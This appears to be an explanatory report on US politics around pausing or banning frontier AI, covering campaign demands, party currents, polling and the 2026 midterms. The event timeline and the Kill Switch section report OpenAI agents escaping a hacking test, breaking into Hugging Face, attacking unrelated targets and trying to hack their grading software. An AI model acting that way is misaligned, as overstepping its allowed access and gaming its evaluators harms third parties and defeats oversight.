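# Political parties, elite allies and the demand for an AI pause

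## What do AI pause campaigns demand, and which political allies do they need?

An AI pause is a halt to developing artificial intelligence beyond some level of capability until developers meet stated safety conditions. Campaigners want to pause frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which are built by a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They fear that one of these companies will build superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Some want governments to ban superintelligence outright. No major party in the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, has adopted either demand.

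The first large public call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, among them the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The laboratories carried on, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands a few weeks after the letter, wants an international treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Its volunteers march, hand out leaflets and write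 to legislators. StopAI, a smaller American group, wants a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds people, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices. ControlAI, in London, briefs legislators one at a time and asks them to support binding rules on the most powerful systems and a prohibition on superintelligence.

Not everyone who now worries about frontier AI thinks the 2023 letter was right to call for a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

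### Four demands

The phrases "regulating AI" and "slowing AI down" cover four different demands, and a politician can support any one of them without supporting the others.

The most local demand is a limit on data centers, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI. In December 2025, Food & Water Watch and more than 230 other groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers, citing electricity bills, water use and emissions among their reasons. A milder approach uses the tax code. According to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Democratic leaders on the tax-writing committees have made AI and data-center taxation a priority, including a rollback of bonus depreciation, which lets a firm deduct much of the cost of new equipment in the year it buys it.

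Safety rules let development continue but require measures such as testing, audits, incident reports or shutdown controls. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed such rules in the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The operator would have to keep the ability to shut the system down and report any serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. An operator that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

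A company with a working off switch could keep training stronger models under this bill. The bill also excludes systems that a company does not offer to others and incidents within structured testing, so it might not have covered the event that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into another company's systems, but that breach began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

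A pause would apply to AI training itself. The 2023 letter is the clearest example, calling for a minimum pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 has no fixed term. It would stop development of the most powerful systems until a new federal department has its staff and safety rules in place, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

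The same bill contains the fourth demand, a permanent ban on superintelligence, which it defines more broadly than most people do. According to the bill text quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, an AI also counts as superintelligent if it has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". A system could meet that test and still be worse than people at most tasks.

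The four demands answer different complaints, so someone who supports the third need not support the first two. A homeowner who opposes a data center because of her power bill may not object to the same building three states away, or to whatever model a company trains there. Someone who worries about superintelligence may not object to data centers that serve hospitals. And a moratorium on construction leaves existing chips running and lets companies build abroad, so frontier AI could still advance rapidly under even a strict one, at least for a while.

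The gap between safety rules and a pause is harder to see, and Amodei is the best test case for it, since he asks for more binding law than most legislators do. In a second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a federal statute and in the same breath called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes developers can build it safely. (He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.)

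Yet the details of Amodei's proposal come close to the pause he rejects. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists them: risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally; compulsory tests, with regulators able to block a release or a training run; outside evaluators with the same access as an employee; a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors; and a block on models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. If an agency set such a threshold just above today's models and no company could show the gains, development would pause until someone met the safety conditions. The difference is that Amodei would let a company continue until it reaches a threshold and fails a test, whereas PauseAI wants everyone to stop first and restart only after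 proving safety. How much this matters in practice depends on the thresholds, for which Amodei proposes no values.

OpenAI's leaders take a similar position on superintelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, ask for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The limits would rise as confidence in safety grows, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), whereas a ban has no schedule for loosening.

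People can also support a pause on AI development without supporting a ban on superintelligence, or the reverse. Someone might want a halt now so that superintelligence arrives later and in safer hands, while a supporter of a permanent ban might let companies keep improving less capable AI without a pause.

### Events from January 2025 to December 2026

The politics of all four demands changed quickly in the second half of 2026. These are the dates that matter most.

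- 20 January 2025: Donald Trump returned to office and on the same day revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. His administration went on to favor light regulation and heavy investment in infrastructure.
- July 2026: A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction, escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models and code. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 puts the attack at 11 to 13 July; the company disclosed its part in it on 21 July. Amodei later wrote that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the software that graded them.
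- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 125 million views, by the count in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He also floated a "temporary ban on improving model capabilities", as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* records.
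- 12 September 2026: Amodei published his first essay, which urged companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed embedded outside evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and talks with authoritarian governments. Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too; Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reproduces the exchange.
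- 14 September 2026: Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", in posts that Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* quotes at length.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the margins at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House.
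- 30 November 2026: Amodei published his second essay, and Altman and Brockman their post on superintelligence. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.
- 1 December 2026: Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer of New York as their leader, by 38 votes to 12 over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, as Smith and Worcester (2026) reported in *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

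Amodei's September essay proposed pacing, which he wrote "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman and Musk endorsed that proposal, not a pause. Of the insiders who made news that month, Coxon came closest to the campaigns' position, and he had just left his position in the industry.

### What makes a political opening

"Political opportunity structure" is social movement scholars' term for the features of a political system and its current alignments that affect how easy collective action is and how likely it is to succeed. Successful movements are rarer than grievances, so scholars reason that something outside the movement must explain part of the difference. In 1996 the sociologist Doug McAdam compared several colleagues' lists of these features and reduced them to four dimensions. Scholars still disagree about how to measure these dimensions, but the four work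 well enough as a checklist.

McAdam's first dimension is the openness of institutions, that is, how readily the formal political system admits a challenger's claims. For AI the door is opening partway: Democrats will control committees, hearings and subpoenas from January 2027, though access has not always meant access for the public. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that when Schumer last led a majority he held nine private forums on AI, which technology executives attended and reporters could not. (The two had objected to the format in 2023, so they are not neutral witnesses.)

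The next factor is the stability of elite alignments, because outsiders can use divisions among the powerful. Several such divisions appeared in September 2026. Three company heads contradicted the president. Within his party, Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI, while Speaker Mike Johnson warned against any emergency action. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* describes this split and one among the Democrats.

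The third dimension is the presence of elite allies, meaning people or bodies with institutional power who back the movement's demand. Who these allies are depends heavily on the exact demand. Safety rules have backers in both parties and among the leaders of the largest companies, while a pause has the backing of Sanders, Casar and some employees of AI companies who endorsed their bill.

The last factor is the state's capacity and propensity for repression, meaning whether the authorities can punish protest and are inclined to. American campaigners march and lobby freely, although police have arrested StopAI members during blockades, and Trump ended one of his September posts with a warning to "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". Such threats probably deter employees from speaking out more than they deter volunteers from protesting.

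### Who could grant each demand

Different people have the power to grant each of the four demands, so each demand requires different allies. County boards, utility regulators and state legislatures can restrict data centers without federal approval. Democrats will hold 30 governorships after November, six more than before, and Lau and colleagues note that many of the party's candidates promised to act on data centers. States can also write safety rules. California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois already have AI laws, which The National Law Review expects to keep setting the baseline for companies.

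A pause would need the federal government, because if a single state passed one, developers could train their models elsewhere. Democrats in Congress are far from united behind a pause, but even if all of them voted for one, their 56 senators would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a Senate filibuster. Trump could then veto the bill. He said before the election that he would "become Mr. Veto", as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

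Schumer has mentioned reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, as a way to act without Republicans. But reconciliation covers only taxes, spending and debt. Democrats could use it to pass a tax on data centers, the demand with the least bearing on superintelligence, though the president could still veto it. They almost certainly could not use it to order a stop to training frontier models.

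Until January 2029, a federal pause most needs the support of the president or, failing that, a large bloc of his party. Trump's stated view is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Johnson has said that the country "cannot put a moratorium on this" because China would overtake it. After 2029, a Democratic president might change the prospects for a pause, which gives campaigners a reason to care about that party's internal arguments now. A lasting pause would also need the support of other governments, above all China's, because a law that binds American companies would not stop foreign rivals.

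Company heads are unusual allies because they can't pass a law, but each could quickly halt work at his own firm. Two have partly done so. In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safeguards, which it said came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic followed with a six-week delay. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, responded to the September appeals by saying that companies frightened of their own unreleased models should slow down and stop pretending to need permission.

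That criticism is fair to make of any executive who blames his rivals for his own speed. The case for common rules still stands, because one company's halt lets the others catch up or pull ahead, and Altman and Brockman complain that they make large safety decisions without knowing what other laboratories do. A firm that stops for a few weeks helps the pause campaigns by proving that stopping is possible, but it also hurts them by strengthening the view that a few weeks, chosen by the firm, are enough.

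### Wide worry, few sponsors

The shortage of allies needs explaining because many Americans are worried about AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while only about one in ten felt more excited than concerned. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

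The exit poll is weaker evidence for a pause than it first appears. The question asked about AI and data centers together, so the figure combines voters worried about their electricity bills with those worried about humanity's survival. It measures how much the issue mattered to voters' choices, not which side they took, so someone who wants more data centers for the jobs could have given the same answer. The cost of living and corruption also dominated the campaign, according to NPR, so it is hard to treat the result as a verdict on frontier AI.

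Still, politicians have read it as a demand for some kind of action. Democrats plan many bills on AI systems and data-center development for January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). A pause was not among the three priorities Schumer named for his majority the day after the election. Murray and Miranda's *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises* lists them as the cost of living, corruption, and a check on Trump's "chaos at home and abroad". Van Hollen, whom Sanders supported for leader, favored a joint committee on AI, which would be a place to discuss demands, but he lost by 26 votes.

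Sanders went to the Senate floor the next day. In the post announcing his speech, which Phillips (2026) reproduces in *Call Me A Radical*, he called AI a national emergency and demanded "a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence." He also argued that voters "in every part of this country" had responded well to candidates who opposed AI's advance. If he is right, something between those voters and Congress is turning their wish to stop AI development into bills that let it continue. But most people who worry about AI may want exactly such bills, and a pause may have few sponsors because it has few committed supporters. An exit poll with a single item on "AI and data centers" cannot show which explanation is correct.

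## Do voters see AI risk as either party's issue?

Public worry about AI is most useful to a campaign when a party expects to win votes by acting on it. Political scientists study that expectation through issue ownership, voters' settled belief that one party cares more about a problem and handles it better. John Petrocik set out the theory in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996), arguing that candidates try to make the election about problems their party already has a reputation for solving and seldom try to change voters' minds about policy. Democrats therefore talk about health care and pensions, while Republicans talk about crime and defense. A voter who trusts each party on its own issues may vote for either one, depending on which problem is on her mind at the time.

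Petrocik thought these reputations rest on a long record of attention to a problem. He also described a short-term "lease". When voters blame the party in power for a bad economy, for example, the other party holds the advantage on the economy until voters find a reason to blame that party instead.

Patrick Egan's *Partisan Priorities* (2013) found that parties earn their reputations as owners of an issue by giving it priority. In office, they passed more laws and spent more money on the issues they owned, but their policies were no more popular than the other party's and their results were no better. They also paid less attention to public opinion on those issues, because committed supporters pulled them toward stronger positions than the average voter held. If Egan is right, a campaign with an unusually strong demand has good reason to want a party to own its issue.

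Pollsters usually measure issue ownership by asking which party would handle a problem better. Loyal partisans tend to name their own party whatever the problem, so the informative answers come from independents, people who name the other party, and people who say "neither". Asking which party cares more about the problem measures something different. Stefaan Walgrave, Jonas Lefevere and Anke Tresch argued in 2012 that a voter can associate an issue with one party and still think another would handle it better.

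Salience, the weight an issue has in a voter's choice, should be measured separately from ownership because an issue can matter a great deal to voters even when neither party owns it. For example, Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) found that the economy was the issue voters most wanted candidates to talk about in summer 2026, yet 37% of Americans agreed more with Democrats on economic policy and 36% with Republicans.

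### Which party voters trust on AI

NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters about AI between 27 February and 3 March 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and that voters trusted neither party to deal with it. Particle.news' *NBC Poll* reports that 20% said Republicans would handle AI better, 19% said Democrats, 33% said neither and 24% said the two were about the same. RankedBrief's *America Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It* reports that AI was the only issue in the poll on which neither party led.

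Seven weeks later, Democrats seemed to have a small lead. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,001 registered voters on 17–20 April and found that 51% preferred Democrats and 46% Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Independents preferred Democrats by 54% to 46%, as did 13% of Republicans. But nearly everyone in the Fox survey picked a party, whereas more than half of NBC's respondents chose one of the two answers that didn't favour either party. The Fox result therefore probably shows which way people lean when pressed rather than a settled belief.

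The midterm election doesn't seem to have settled whether voters see AI as either party's issue. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* reports that roughly half of Democratic House voters in the final data from CNN's exit poll thought neither party could handle AI better. On the economy, Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite* lists early exit-poll figures in which only 20% of all voters said "neither", while 43% chose Democrats and 38% chose Republicans. The AI figure covers only Democratic voters, but they ought to be the most likely to think Democrats would handle an issue better.

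Democrats have a better chance of becoming the party that voters associate with the issue, at least on data centers. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centers central to their winning campaigns (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes House candidates in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who did the same. After the vote, Casar told his colleagues that the new House majority "must make it a top priority" to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". On Egan's account, such promises build issue ownership only if laws and money follow.

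### How far apart the parties' voters are

Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it did until June 2025, when the parties were nearly even, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reprints these figures, which count independents with the party they lean toward. By June 2026 the national figure had risen slightly to 52%, according to Hickok and Rotenberg.

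Other questions show a clear gap by 2026. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 people whether they would "oppose" or "support" new data centers "in your area". Its *AI Topline* (2026) gives the wording, and its *AI W38 Topline* (2026) breaks the answers down by party. In October, Ipsos asked its standing panel of American adults about AI's effect on society and about particular risks. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the results.

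| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap, Democrats minus Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 57% | 51% | 39% | 18 points | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% | 16 points | ABC News |
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% | 30 points | ABC News |
| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI | 68% | 63% | 55% | 13 points | ABC News |
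| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% | 16 points | ABC News |

The widest partisan gap is over inequality, on which the parties already disagreed. Majorities in both parties see a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems (73% of all adults) and that it will eliminate many jobs (65%). The gap on extinction is smaller than the one on inequality but larger than those on hacking and jobs. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to rate the risk of extinction as high, but most Democrats don't.

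Whether the gap has widened depends on what people are judging. Pew's tie in 2025 and ABC's 16-point gap in 2026 come from different questions, so comparing them can't show a trend. The annual Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations is better evidence of change. Democrats and Republicans held roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024. By May 2026 Democrats had almost no favorable view of them, while Republicans had warmed to them, according to The Washington Times (2026). The change coincided with Trump's return to office and his support for the industry, so some Democrats may dislike the companies because he backs them.

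### Regulation, a pause and a ban

Regulation is popular in both parties. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Most voters in an October 2026 Reuters poll wanted new rules and thought Congress and the Trump administration took the risks too lightly (Courtney Rozen, Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026). More Republicans want the federal government to take the lead on regulation than want state governments to, by 48% to 15% in Annenberg's survey. Among Democrats, the split was 57% to 15%.

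Republicans and Democrats differ more over whether to trust the United States to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 44% of adults trusted the country at least somewhat to do so effectively, while 47% had little or no trust. Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* reports a significant divide between the parties on this question.

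Poll questions about the speed of AI development come closer to measuring support for a pause. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Fox survey that Balara (2025) describes, eight in ten registered voters preferred developing AI carefully over advancing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in every group chose caution, though Democrats did so more often than Republicans. But people who think AI is developing too fast may only want it to slow down. Amodei, for example, thinks that AI is moving too fast but rejects a pause.

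Pollsters have asked less often about a pause itself. Rethink Priorities, a research group, estimated in 2023 that 51% of American adults would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose it. The best-known figure on banning superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. It surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 and reported that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. The 64% combines people who want a conditional halt with people who want a permanent ban.

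Neither headline figure shows how Democrats and Republicans differ. The answers to related questions on speed and extinction suggest that a pause would start with more support among Democrats, but this is a guess. Voters have also had little reason to form a firm view of a pause, because so few politicians have proposed one.

### How much AI weighed in the 2026 vote

In an October New York Times and Siena poll, fewer than 1% of voters named AI and data centers as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup's respondents ranked the subject tenth of 11, ahead of only climate change. Both results appear in an analysis by the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes most AI regulation. But in the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor.

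These results are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions. The Times and Siena made voters choose one issue, while the exit pollsters let them rate each factor separately, so a voter could call every factor major. Nearly nine in ten called the cost of living a major factor, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026). When the exit pollsters asked for a single top issue, AI wasn't on the list. AI was therefore a secondary concern for many voters and the deciding issue for very few.

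Campaigning on data centers may not have made voters care much more about AI. In Ohio, where Brown ran on the subject and voters passed 21 local measures to restrict data centers, 55% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. The figures were 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi, and all three were close to the national figure. If local campaigns had made voters care more, Ohio's figure would probably be noticeably higher.

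### Reconciling the exit polls

The networks' exit-poll results are mostly not independent evidence, because one firm, SSRS, ran the poll for a consortium of media organizations. The CNN results in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters — but Democrats aren't popular either* (2026) and the NBC results in Gândul's list both show 39% naming the economy as the top issue, 32% naming democracy and 38% approving of Trump. Agreement between CNN and NBC about AI therefore doesn't corroborate either result. The sample was large, at more than 75,000 voters according to The Blaze's account of NBC's plans.

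The widely repeated claim that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good is probably wrong. NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report, attributed it to the NBC exit poll. In CNN's final data, 65% of Democratic House voters thought AI would mostly hurt society. For the whole electorate to reach two-thirds, Republican voters would have to be even more hostile to AI than Democratic voters, but ABC's poll found the opposite two weeks earlier. According to Cato, the share who expected harm was 58% in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi. A national figure in the high fifties would fit these results, and "two-thirds" may have started as a description of Democratic voters.

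HeadTopics' *Voters Reject AI Giants* reports that 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial, and that this group split 67 to 30 for Democrats. The summary is a weak source, since it wrongly dates the election to 2024, but its numbers are consistent with better sources. KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups* (2026) reports that women favored Democrats by 19 points and men by 2, which implies a national margin of about 11 points and a Democratic share near 55%. If 67% of the 23% voted Democratic, they made up 15.4% of the electorate, or 28% of all Democratic voters. That matches CNN's final data, in which just under three in ten Democratic voters called AI data centers crucial. The 23% also fits NBC's total of 56%, if the other 33% said "major". The split is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

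### Why 8.5 points is not AI's effect

Suppose the split is right. Voters who called AI crucial then supplied

0.23 × (67 − 30) ≈ 8.5 points

of a Democratic margin of about 11. It is tempting to conclude that AI won the election, or most of it.

The sum only shows where the margin came from. To find out how far AI moved the result, one would need to know how the same people would have voted if AI had never come up:

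effect = 0.23 × (37 − the margin they would have given Democrats anyway)

AI moved the result by 2.3 points if these voters would otherwise have split 62 to 35, a margin of 27, but it had no effect if they would have split 67 to 30 anyway. Exit polls can't show how they would have voted otherwise, since each voter votes only once.

Many of these voters were probably Democrats already. Of the people who voted for a Democratic House candidate, 98% disapproved of Trump. They also had other reasons for their vote. 62% called government corruption crucial and 59% called the cost of living crucial, so at least a fifth must have named both. Repeating the calculation for each of those factors would count the same votes several times, and the total could easily exceed the whole margin.

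Age makes this problem worse. Voters under 30 swung 34 points toward Democrats in two years, according to KJZZ, and adults under 30 are also the most likely to call AI bad for society, at 65% in ABC's poll. A young voter who is angry about prices and deportations and uneasy about AI adds to the 8.5 points even if AI had no influence on her vote. An effect of AI ought to show most clearly among people who backed Trump in 2024 and then defected. The leading reasons the pollster G. Elliott Morris gave for their defection in Weekend Reading's *Midterms Debrief with G. Elliott Morris* were the cost of living, immigration and Trump's personal conduct.

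Republicans are the best counterexample. Most of them told CBS's exit pollsters that they opposed a new data center in their area, but they still voted mostly for Republican candidates. AI may well have tipped close races, and Brown's campaign in Ohio is a reasonable place to look for an effect. But CBS News (2026) read the national vote as a referendum on Trump, and the AI figures are not strong evidence against that reading.

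### Data centers or catastrophic risk

The exit-poll item combined AI and data centers, so other questions are needed to tell which one voters had in mind. Data centers drew broader opposition. Hickok and Rotenberg report that 76% of voters in the NBC exit poll opposed a new data center in their community. By comparison, a third of adults in ABC's poll saw a high risk of extinction. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that opposition rose from 49% in Annenberg's survey early in the year to 61% by summer. Critics in the report complained of noise, falling property values, water use and electricity bills.

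Between Annenberg's two survey waves, opposition rose from 48% to 60% among heavy AI users and by the same amount among light users. This suggests that dislike of the technology isn't behind the backlash, since heavy users should otherwise have resisted it. Among people aged 65 and over, opposition rose from 41% to 57%.

However, CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. For some people, a data center may be the one part of AI their county can refuse, and voting against it may be a protest against the whole industry. But that general unease covers jobs, hacking, inequality and much else, and few of those worries lead naturally to a pause.

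Abdul El-Sayed's winning Senate campaign in Michigan came closest to testing whether catastrophic risk alone appeals to voters, because he called for a ban on superintelligence. But Curi (2026) notes in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that he also tied AI explicitly to jobs and affordability, so even in Michigan it is hard to tell how many people voted for him because of the ban.

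## Why have Democrats embraced AI regulation but not a pause?

Most Democrats who want to regulate AI have concerns that a company could address while still building stronger models. It could pay for its own electricity, let outsiders test its models, or bargain with workers over automation. The demand for a pause rests on a different concern, that nobody knows how to control the next generation of models. The Democrats who have made that concern central to their case are mainly progressives.

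Four currents in the Democratic Party approach AI differently. Abundance Democrats want the country to build more, including power plants and computing capacity. Labor Democrats care most about jobs and bargaining power, while anti-monopoly Democrats worry about the power of large corporations. Progressives around Sanders share many of these concerns but now also argue that AI could destroy humanity. The currents overlap and none has a formal program on all four demands, so the table shows tendencies.

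| Current | Limits on data centers | Safety rules | Pause | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Prefers more power supply to a halt | Open to rules that don't slow building much | Little sign of support | No common position |
| Labor | Divided, since construction unions gain work | Supportive, with most interest in AI at work | No common position | No common position |
| Anti-monopoly | Wants companies to bear the costs | Supports liability, wary of licenses | No common position | No common position |
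| Progressives around Sanders | Moratorium until Congress passes a safety law | Supportive | Supportive | Supportive |

### Abundance, labor and anti-monopoly Democrats

Abundance Democrats take their name from a 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, who blame Democratic governments for making it slow and expensive to build homes, power lines and clean energy. The book opens in an imagined 2050 in which AI has shortened the working week. Democrats who think this way see an electricity shortage as a reason to build power plants, and they think a moratorium on data centers would repeat the mistake of obstructing construction.

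In 2025, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, whose quick repair of a collapsed highway is one of the book's success stories, welcomed Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on data centers in his state. In his February 2026 budget address, he set terms for construction rather than trying to stop it, asking developers to bring their own power or pay for new supply.

The abundance argument is compatible with a pause on frontier AI, because someone can want plentiful housing and fast trains without wanting superintelligence. Klein himself wrote in a 2023 newspaper column that society had to either adapt to AI much faster or make an enforceable collective decision to slow it down. But abundance Democrats expect new technology to supply much of the prosperity they promise, so they would probably want strong evidence of danger before giving any of it up.

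Unions want a say in how employers use AI. After its 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that stops studios from forcing writers to use AI. California's labor federation backed a 2025 bill to prevent employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Neither measure restricts how laboratories train their models, so a union could win every protection of this kind without slowing the development of superintelligence.

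Data centers divide the labor movement more directly. Electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers build them, and a moratorium would take work from these workers, so the construction unions have generally supported the boom. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, includes both the building trades and unions whose members fear AI will replace them, so it can't easily back a halt to construction.

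Union leaders have started to share platforms with the pause campaigns. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler and American Federation of Teachers president Randi Weingarten, along with Republicans, as speakers at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference the Future of Life Institute held in Washington in September. A place on the program isn't an endorsement of a pause, though. Weingarten's union had agreed in 2025 to run an AI training academy for teachers with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

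Anti-monopoly Democrats see AI as a new source of power for companies that already have too much. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, opened an inquiry in 2024 into Microsoft, Amazon and Google's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts joined Van Hollen and Senator Richard Blumenthal in December 2025 to ask technology companies whether their data centers were raising household electricity bills.

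People in this current also have a reason to distrust some safety rules. When Altman asked senators in 2023 to create an agency that would license powerful models, critics suspected him of wanting to keep competitors out. A license that costs a large company very little can be too expensive for a startup. Strict rules could also discourage open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Khan praised these models as a check on the dominant companies.

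The suspicion applies less well to a pause than to licensing. A pause above some level of capability would stop the leading companies first and let smaller ones catch up to that level. But a pause usually ends in some form of licensing, so an anti-monopoly Democrat would still have to decide whether to trust the agency that issued the permits.

### How Sanders moved from data centers to superintelligence

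On 25 March 2026, Sanders introduced a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (Sanders 2026), which tied the end of the moratorium to a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York was to introduce the House version, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*.

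The bill's opening passages cite the 2023 pause letter and the warnings of Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, even though the bill resembles a local demand applied nationwide. Sanders was using construction as leverage, since companies that wanted new buildings would have to accept a safety law first.

In June, Sanders also proposed a public wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The fund is somewhat at odds with a pause, because if the public owned a share of these companies, it would gain from the growth that a pause is meant to interrupt.

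By September Sanders was calling AI an existential threat to humanity, but he hasn't dropped his older arguments. When NPR interviewed him about the new Congress, he spoke of jobs, privacy, children's mental health and democracy. McQue, in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, reports his call for a ban as a further demand. That order probably reflects what most voters worry about.

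### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, before its text was ready (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They introduced it on 23 September.

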